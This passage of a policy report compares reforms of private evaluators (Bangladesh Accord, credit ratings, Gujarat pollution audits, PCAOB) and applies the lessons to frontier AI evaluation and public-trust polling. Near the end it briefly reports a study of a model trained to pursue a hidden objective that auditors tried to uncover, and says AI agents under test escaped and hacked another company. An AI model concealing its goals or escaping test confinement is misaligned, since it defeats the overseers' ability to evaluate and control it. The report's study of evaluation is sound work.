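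Private auditors had inspected at least two of the building's five factories under a scheme that Western brands used, and the factories had kept their orders. One of the auditors was TÜV Rheinland, the firm that certified PIP's breast implants. These "social audits" cover child labour, working hours, fire exits and similar matters. The firms involved argued that judging a building's structure was not part of the job, which would mean that nobody was checking the structure for the brands that relied on the audits.

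Within a month of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that courts could enforce. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) counted 67 signatory companies by early July. By July 2015, 220 had signed, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. The brands paid for the programme according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to 500,000 dollars a year each. The unions' seats mattered because the brands also had an interest in keeping clothes cheap.

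#### How the Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required a chief inspector who was not employed by any brand, union or factory. Its steering committee could not interfere with the inspector's work unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The Accord's engineers examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The factory and its workers' representatives received the report within two weeks of the inspection, and the public could read it, along with the repair plan, within six.

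If a factory still refused to make repairs after warnings from the Accord, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it. Suppose five of these brands each buy a fifth of a factory's output. If only one stops buying over a missing fire door, the factory loses 20 percent of its sales and looks for another buyer. Under the Accord, it loses all five and some 200 possible replacements. More than 100 factories lost access to the signatory brands in this way.

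The brands also had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, through loans, higher prices or other means. If a brand failed, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of its home country. Unions brought two such cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

#### Repairs and their limits

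In the first five years, the factories completed about 85 percent of the repairs that the first inspections called for. By mid-2020 the figure was above 90 percent, across some 1,600 factories. These percentages count a new cable the same as a new fire alarm system, and some of the slowest repairs were expensive ones. The inspections also left out boilers. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord later added boilers to its inspections.

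Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies had set up a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which did not give unions an equal share of control. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had finished 93 percent of their repairs. Both programmes had competent engineers, public progress reports and large buyers that would leave together, so these may have mattered more than the unions' half-share and the arbitration clause. Repairs went much more slowly in the government's own programme for factories outside both programmes. Those factories often had no big foreign customer to press them or to help with the cost.

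#### The handover in 2020

Many factory owners resented the Accord, and one whose factory had lost its customers went to court. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. After several delays, the Accord and the factory owners' association agreed in May 2019 to move the work to a new local body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council. The council took over the office, staff and inspections on 1 June 2020.

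Owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats on the council's board. Campaigners objected that owners would now help run inspections of their own factories, and that the unions' share of the votes had fallen from half to a third. The owners and the government replied that a foreign-run body should not police a national industry indefinitely. That was a fair point, but it was not a reason to give the owners seats.

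The new council also had no contract of its own letting unions take brands to arbitration, and in 2021 the global unions threatened to leave it. Brands and unions then signed a new International Accord, which took effect that September and restored the brands' binding duties. The council kept doing the inspections in Bangladesh.

### Credit ratings after 2008

Rating agencies across the industry failed on mortgage securities, and much of the blame fell on the practice of letting issuers choose and pay them. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a remedy proposed by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota. A new board, supervised by the SEC and with a majority of investors, would have chosen the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. Issuers would still have paid, and they could have bought a second rating elsewhere, but at least one rating would have come from an agency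 the issuer had not picked.

When the House and Senate combined their bills into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, they replaced the board with a study. According to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011), the law gave the SEC two years to report and then told it to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one, but it was also free to decide that no system was necessary.

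SEC staff finished the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the report gave the SEC three options: assign rating agencies, strengthen an existing rule under which issuers share their data with agencies they have not hired so that those agencies can publish their own ratings, or look for other ways to pay for ratings. The staff did not choose between them and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. The SEC did not go on to create an assignment system, although the instruction to study the matter and make rules was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026, under the title *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

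#### Why assignment was not adopted

The SEC never formally rejected the idea, so some of its reasons for not adopting it have to be inferred. Some of the difficulties were real. Somebody would have had to set the fees, investors might have mistaken an assigned rating for a government guarantee, and there were doubts about whether the plan was constitutional.

The board would also have struggled to share out the work. Eight agencies were registered to rate structured products, and the three largest, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, had issued about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings. An equal lottery would have sent five of every eight jobs to the other five agencies, which had issued about 6 percent. If the board had assigned work by experience, nearly all of it would have gone back to the largest three.

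Both sides lobbied the SEC. Its *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* records a meeting with Standard & Poor's in May 2012 and two with Franken that July. The SEC had dozens of other Dodd-Frank rules to write, and the law set no penalty for failing to write this one. Delay favoured the rating agencies, which only needed the existing system to continue.

The agencies came under closer supervision. The SEC opened an Office of Credit Ratings in 2012, and its staff examine every registered agency each year. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings, so the staff check conduct and procedures. In the examinations covered by SEC (2025), they reported breaches at eight of the ten agencies. At one large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company while owning its securities. At a small one, a senior employee involved in sales talked with an analyst about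 the need to change many ratings, though the agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

#### Market share

At the end of 2023, Standard & Poor's had 50 percent of all outstanding ratings, Moody's 32 percent and Fitch 12 percent. Their combined share was 94 percent, down from 99 percent in 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2024) puts their share of the industry's revenue at 91 percent.

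Because most outstanding ratings are for government bonds, the overall figures understate the change in the market where the failure happened. The three firms' share of ratings on asset-backed securities had fallen to 67 percent by the end of 2023, partly because a competitor, DBRS, reclassified some of its ratings. *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026) reported that Kroll, an agency founded in 2010, led the rating of mortgage-backed securities in 2025.

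Investors who distrusted the old agencies may have helped the new ones grow. But issuers still choose the agency, so a newcomer can also gain business by giving more generous ratings. Market share can't show which happened.

### Seven conditions compared

The table rates the ten main cases on seven conditions that might help a reform work. Each entry describes the arrangement after the failure. "System blamed" means that people blamed the whole system, not just one firm. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

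| Case | System blamed | Credible successor | Technical capacity | Secure funding | Access and legal powers | End of client choice | Published results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Better |
| Company accounts, Germany | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too early to say |
| House building, New Zealand | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Stricter but slow |
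| Tower blocks, England | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Stricter but slow |
| Company audit, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Better |
| Boeing, US | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Medical devices, EU | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Stricter but slow |
| Nuclear plants (INPO), US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Better |
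| Garment factories (Accord), Bangladesh | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better |
| Credit ratings, US | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Little change |

In all four cases marked "better", blame fell on the system, funding was secure, and access was backed by law or contract. Most of the other cases also met these three conditions, so even if the conditions are necessary, they are not enough. Funding was secure in every case, including that of the rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate.

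Technical capacity and a credible successor separate the cases better. All four successes had both, and none of the other six had both. In the German and rating-agency cases, the staff existed, but BaFin had shared in the Wirecard failure, and nobody was ready to replace the agencies. A successor that did well is easy to call credible afterwards, so judgments of credibility are open to hindsight. Capacity is less open to this objection, because observers could measure the shortages of inspectors in New Zealand and England, and of certifiers in Europe, before anyone knew how the reforms would turn out.

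Ending clients' choice of evaluator is less closely tied to success than the theory would suggest. Clients had no such choice under INPO or the Accord, but the same was true of the two building reforms that ran into delays, and American audit seems to have improved while clients still chose their auditors. This doesn't show that client choice is harmless, because the building reforms removed the client's power to punish a strict inspector without providing enough inspectors. Publication has a similarly mixed record, and INPO is the main example of success without it.

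These cases are also famous, so they are unlikely to be a representative sample. They leave out evaluators that quietly corrected their own problems and bad evaluators that nobody has caught. Even in a representative sample, ten cases would be too few to test seven conditions. If none of the conditions had any effect and each appeared in half of all reforms by chance, the probability that at least one would appear in all four successes would be about 36 percent.

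## Experiments and statistical studies of evaluators

Unlike a case history, an experiment can include a comparison group that stays under the old rules. The most informative experiment on private evaluators took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors, then measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

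The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants in the state. In 1996 the state's High Court, believing that the board's inspections were failing, ordered the plants with the most potential to pollute to get a yearly private audit as well. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the board.

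The scheme required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. They could also lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The board hardly used the reports, and industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

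Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

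- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

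Late in the second year the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 percent were. The auditors had reported 73 percent of the plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. A reading just under the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which makes sense if the auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

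Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. Under the new system, the gap shrank to about 5 points. The gap disappeared for air pollutants and fell from 27 to 11 points for water pollutants.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, which suggests that the system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

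Around 30 percent of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, which is a weakness because the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file. When the researchers reweighted the data to resemble the full set of plants, the estimated fall in false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). This result is less secure than the one about the auditors. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping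 because those plants had bad records and their other readings were also high. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Pollution could fall without more plants meeting the limit because the dirtiest plants made the cuts. They had more reason to, since an honest report could shut them down but posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent.

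The results for air and water also suggest that honest evaluation changed what plants did only where they expected someone to act on it. Reporting improved most for air, but the measurable fall in emissions was in water, which the board treated as a priority.

Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about 1,300 dollars per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about 7,300 dollars. They call these estimates tentative because the figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were re-checking.

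### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear answers.

The four changes also depend on one another, so a regulator that adopts only the cheapest may get no benefit. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, which counteracts the re-checks. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford to do the measurements.

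Some evidence bears on individual parts of the reform. Under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect their pay. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though nobody randomised its timing and something else could have changed that winter. The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had just had a client re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that re-checks could happen anywhere. If so, the comparison group improved a little too, and the experiment slightly understates the reform's effect.

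*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the study's funder, 3ie, recommended random assignment of auditors, set payments and re-checks by outside experts. 3ie's summary, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, says that the board acted on the advice to assign auditors at random for a predetermined fee. If the board did so without re-checks, the experiment can't show how well the new scheme should work.

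### More visits by public inspectors

The same researchers also tested public inspection at the same time, hiring recently retired staff of the pollution board to make extra visits to a random half of a larger sample of plants. This raised the average from about two inspections a year to four. Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that the board cited the extra-inspection plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Pollution at those plants was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the final analysis, found only a slight rise in compliance.

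In 2013 the researchers blamed the number of steps between an inspection and a penalty, but by 2018 they gave more weight to which plants were inspected. The experiment assigned the extra visits at random, whereas the board normally sent inspectors where it expected trouble. It visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it thought dirtiest up to ten times. In Duflo and colleagues' model of the board's behaviour, inspections assigned by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

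If 5 of 100 plants are so dirty that the board would shut them down, 20 random visits will reach one of them on average. The other 19 visits will turn up violations that lead to a warning letter at most. If officials instead visit the 20 plants they most suspect, and those include three of the five, they will reach three times as many of the dirtiest plants. So both explanations can be true, because random visits mostly find offences that the board would not punish heavily.

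The figure of three comes from simulations, not from a comparison of two randomly chosen groups, so it depends on the model being right. Duflo and colleagues also found that the board knew little about how much plants polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Its officials were guessing well from poor information, and honest audits would have given them better information. Discretion also lets officials avoid inspecting their friends. A few random visits guard against that and provide an estimate of how common violations are, which targeted visits can't.

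Random public inspections had better results in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not picked. Relative to the workplaces not picked, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. One possible reason for the better results is that an employer can often fix a dangerous machine once and cheaply, while a plant has to pay to clean its waste water every day.

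*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Sudarshan, 2025) reports a later experiment in Surat on 317 plants with devices that measured particulates continuously. Randomly chosen plants had to hold a permit for each unit they emitted, while the rest stayed under the ordinary rules. Emissions were 20 to 30 percent lower under the permit system. Both groups had the same devices, so the difference came from requiring permits for the measured emissions rather than from better measurement.

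### Public inspection of company auditors

No one has run an experiment like Gujarat's on company audits. Economists have instead studied accidental differences in when and where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspected audit firms. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many other things about company accounts in the same few years.

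Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once the new oversight had begun, as measured by how much share prices moved when a company announced unexpected profits. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so they could compare companies already under it with others that weren't yet. To use invented figures, if a certain surprise used to raise the price by 3 percent and now raises it by 4, investors trust the company's figures more.

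This is good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about accuracy, because the mere existence of a new agency could have reassured investors, as a federal licence for polio vaccine reassured parents in 1955.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies that were open to American inspection with those whose governments refused to let the inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits, and statistical controls can only partly account for those differences.

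The improvement seems to extend beyond the audits that inspectors might review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that foreign audit firms inspected by the PCAOB also did better audits for clients not listed in the United States, whose audits the PCAOB could not inspect. This is somewhat reassuring after the KPMG leak, in which the firm improved only the audits it knew inspectors would see.

More warnings don't always mean better audits. If an auditor warns about 10 clients, of which 6 fail, then becomes nervous about inspectors and warns about 20, of which 7 fail, it has caught one more failure but raised nine more false alarms. A study that counts only warnings would treat this as a large improvement. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) came closer to testing accuracy. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's work on financial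 controls, the firm gave more bad reports to clients that deserved them, because their accounts at the time later proved to be wrong.

#### Auditors that left the market

Some of the improvement came from firms that stopped auditing. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had been worse than the small auditors that stayed, judging by their peer reviews and inspections and by how many had avoided such checks. Their clients' next auditors were more likely to warn that the client might not survive.

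The Act raised the cost of auditing in other ways, so inspections may not have caused all of these departures. Losing 600 weak firms was bearable because thousands of clients could find another auditor.

#### Less information for clients

Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the PCAOB. They found that an audit firm's market share had changed after a good or bad report under the old peer reviews, but did not under the PCAOB. They concluded that the public now learned less about the quality of audit firms than before.

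That result looks odd given Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen, but the peer reviews also covered hundreds of small firms, and some of those got bad reports that could help clients choose among them. A peer review also ended in an overall opinion, whereas the PCAOB gives no overall grade and keeps some of its criticism secret.

The finding is compatible with the favourable ones, because inspections can raise the standard of all auditors without helping anyone tell good auditors from bad ones. The higher standard matters more to investors who just want to trust company accounts. But careful auditors, and companies that want to show they have hired one, have lost a useful signal.

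### Who pays for ratings and factory audits

Bond ratings offer an unusually clean test of whether payment by the client affects evaluations, because the two largest agencies began charging issuers at different times. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's did too, its ratings rose to the same level.

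Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that found similar effects. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored complex debt products after the sale judged them more accurately than the staff who rated them for clients. The difference between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades.

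Issuers still paid for their ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but the law exposed rating agencies to more legal risk and supervision. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the law. Ratings became lower, more warnings of default proved false, and investors learned less from downgrades. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had little business and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating more harshly, as officials do when they expect more blame for a wrong approval than for a needless delay.

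The law covered every agency at once, so there was no comparison group, and the financial crisis had already changed how the agencies behaved. DeHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors appeared to rely on them less. The two studies cover different periods and define a good rating differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither examined the ratings of mortgage securities, where the failure had happened.

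Comparing audits with credit ratings suggests that the effect of supervision depends on what the supervisor is allowed to examine. PCAOB inspectors can object to the judgements in an audit, but the SEC is not allowed to regulate the substance of ratings. A rating agency that fears punishment therefore has little to gain from rating more carefully and can get most of the protection it wants by rating lower.

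The largest dataset on individual evaluators comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

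Repairs made since the last visit should reduce the violations found by new and returning auditors alike, so they shouldn't account for a difference between the two. A larger problem is that nobody re-checked these factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. A supplier that pays for its own audit may also be better run than one whose customer insists on paying, so it may have fewer violations to find. The study's findings on pay are more credible because they agree with those from Gujarat, where the researchers assigned the payment system at random and knew the true readings.

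In a later study using the same kind of data, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) found that factories improved more when auditors were highly trained and announced their visits in advance. In the PIP breast implant case, however, announced visits gave the manufacturer time to hide the industrial silicone. The purpose of the visit may explain the difference. Advance notice lets managers collect their records and prepare questions, which helps them whether they want to improve or to cheat.

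### Few firms and rare disasters

Being paid by the client made evaluators more lenient in Gujarat, in factory audits and in bond ratings. Audits of American companies improved while clients continued to pay for them, which shows that supervision can help without changing who pays. Those audits might still be stricter if someone else paid.

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the Gujarat experiment, says it seems reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets if reformers adapt the scheme. Duflo and colleagues were more careful in the article itself, noting that reputation may work better where there are few evaluators, though they added that recent American history gave little reason to rely on it. They also thought complex businesses might need an assigned auditor to stay for several years, because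 learning a client's books takes time.

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than any of these markets, so a Gujarat-style trial would be nearly useless there. If three of six developers, chosen at random, got a new system of evaluation, there would be 20 ways to choose the three, so even if they all did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With four developers, two of them under the new system, it would be one time in six. Randomising separate evaluations instead of whole companies would give a larger sample, since one developer may release several models a year. But the evaluators would soon know about each other's re-checks, as Gujarat's did.

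The rarity of disasters is a bigger obstacle. A plant pollutes every day, so researchers could measure the result six months later. If one AI release in 100 led to a serious accident and better evaluation halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 releases under each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Too many accidents would have to happen for researchers to judge AI evaluators by counting them.

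Checking the evaluators' work directly is more practical. A second team can repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did, and the first team's pay can depend on how closely the results match. This works best where both teams know how to measure what they are testing. The colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, which was good enough for particulates in smoke. But if two teams used the same weak test for deception in an AI model, they could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

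Planting a fault avoids this problem, because whoever planted it knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with an AI system. Researchers at Anthropic, a frontier developer, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Four teams and one model are a tiny sample, but a regulator could repeat the exercise as often as it liked without waiting for an accident.

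Random assignment is harder to apply to AI, though several proposals for AI evaluation include it. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms working in a given year, so a plant was unlikely to be assigned the one it preferred. If only three evaluators can test a frontier model properly, a developer will get its preferred one a third of the time and can easily stay on good terms with all three. A scheme that drives out weak evaluators, as American audit reform did, could also leave some models with nobody qualified to examine them.

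Gujarat's regulator also used its powers, cutting off the water or electricity of almost 10 percent of the state's plants in the year before the experiment. An AI evaluator's report will have less effect on a developer if no one who reads it can delay a release or impose a fine.

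## Surveys of whom the public trusts to check

An accurate evaluator does little good if the public ignores it, so whether replacing a private evaluator works depends partly on whom people want to do the checking. In international surveys, people who distrust others tend to want more government control, even where they think officials are corrupt. A low opinion of government may therefore not stop people from turning to it when private evaluators fail.

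### Distrust and the demand for regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) measured a country's distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" rather than that most people can be trusted. It used four waves of the survey, carried out between 1981 and 2003. It measured regulation mainly by the number of steps an entrepreneur had to complete to open a business legally in 1999.

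Across 57 countries, distrust explained about a third of the variation in regulation. After allowing for income, education and population, a country where 70 percent of people distrust others would have about 54 percent more steps (roughly 15 instead of 10) than one where 40 percent do. The link with labour law was weaker, and the correlation disappeared among poor countries alone. Some exceptions were former communist countries with high distrust and little regulation. Aghion and colleagues thought these countries had not yet settled into a stable pattern.

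Countries differ in many other ways, so comparisons between people in the same country are more informative. Among more than 60,000 respondents, those with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility. Having no confidence in civil servants made almost no difference. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely to favour a planned economy, and people who distrusted the government were 3 points more likely. These effects are small, but people who distrusted officials were not less supportive of government control.

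Aghion and colleagues built a model to explain why, in which people are either "civic" or "uncivic". An uncivic person who starts a business harms everyone else, for example by polluting, and an uncivic official takes bribes. Civic officials can't tell good businesses from bad ones, so they block them all. Uncivic officials let in anyone who pays, so only the most profitable uncivic businesses get through.

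Let α be the civic share of the population and e the harm from each uncivic business. Leaving out a tiny bonus for civic owners, the total value to society is

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e

with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e).

Suppose e is 2. If 90 percent of people are civic, the total is 0.3 without regulation and about −0.01 with it, so people prefer to leave business alone. If only half are civic, the total is −0.5 without regulation and −0.16 with it, so people prefer regulation even though some officials are corrupt and the total is still negative. The preference switches to regulation when the civic share falls below about 73 percent. Corruption can also sustain itself, because children who expect to grow up among bribe-takers have a reason to learn to take bribes.

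The model fits restrictions on businesses better than it fits evaluation. A corrupt official who turns away half of all applicants still prevents some pollution, but a buyer learns nothing from a corrupt inspector's certificate. People who distrust their government could therefore reasonably want it to have the power to stop a product, yet not believe it when it says a product is safe.

### Scandals in the news

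These surveys compare long-standing attitudes, so they don't show how people react to a failure. *Banklash* (Culpepper, Jung and Lee, 2023) tested this with news articles about real bank scandals. The study surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. About 17,500 of them later read one of eight articles, assigned at random. Five described a scandal at a large bank, and a control article carried ordinary news about a non-bank company. Respondents then rated six statements, such as that reckless bank executives should go to jail, and the study combined the ratings into a five-point scale of support for regulation.

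The scandal articles raised support for more regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13 to 17 percent of a standard deviation, which would move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. One of the five articles described how banks had captured their regulators, yet it raised support about as much as the others did. This fits the pattern that Aghion and colleagues found.

A second experiment later that year, with about 17,800 people, used a capture article about a different bank or financial firm in each country. The effect averaged a smaller 0.06 points and was statistically clear only in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The German article, about Wirecard, had no significant effect. Culpepper and colleagues attribute this to features of that article. German readers may also have made up their minds already, since Wirecard had collapsed only a few months earlier.

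The experiments measured opinions just after people had read an article. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports that the effect worked partly through anger, so it may not last. The six statements were also about rules and punishments, so someone could agree with all of them without trusting the regulator to judge whether a bank was sound.

### Before and after a failure

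Pollsters would have to ask the same questions about private evaluators and the regulator, before and after a failure, to find out whether trust moves to the regulator or falls for both. Gallup asked people about the polio vaccine itself in 1955 and 1957, so those polls can't show whether the Cutter cases changed people's trust in the manufacturers' laboratories or the federal one.

Culpepper and Lee, in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, surveyed Australians in 2018, after scandals had led their government to appoint a commission of inquiry into the banks. They found no significant link between people's party identification and their views on financial regulation. This matters because reforms last longer if both sides want them, but a single survey after the event can't show whether the scandals changed anyone's mind.

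AI allows a rough comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and hacked another company. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, put the figure at 53 percent. Opinion had therefore worsened before the July attack and did not worsen further afterwards.

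*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 percent in August. With a sample of that size, a three-point change could easily be chance.

These questions were about AI in general. Americans distrusted both the government and companies to control it well before July. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 people from 17 to 23 February. In that survey, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In Fox News polls, the share of voters confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly fell slightly, from 39 percent in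 2023 to 36 percent in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The September polls found that distrust of the companies was still high. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But Quinnipiac did not repeat Pew's questions, so the two polls can't show whether the companies or the government lost more trust after July.

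### Support for testing

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, even though most distrust it to do so. In February and March 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65 percent answered "too little". If this sample and Pew's both represent the country, at least 32 percent of adults hold both views, because this 65 percent and Pew's 67 percent add up to 32 points more than 100. Many of them may distrust the government because they expect it to do too little, not because they think it is corrupt.

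An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found the same combination. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

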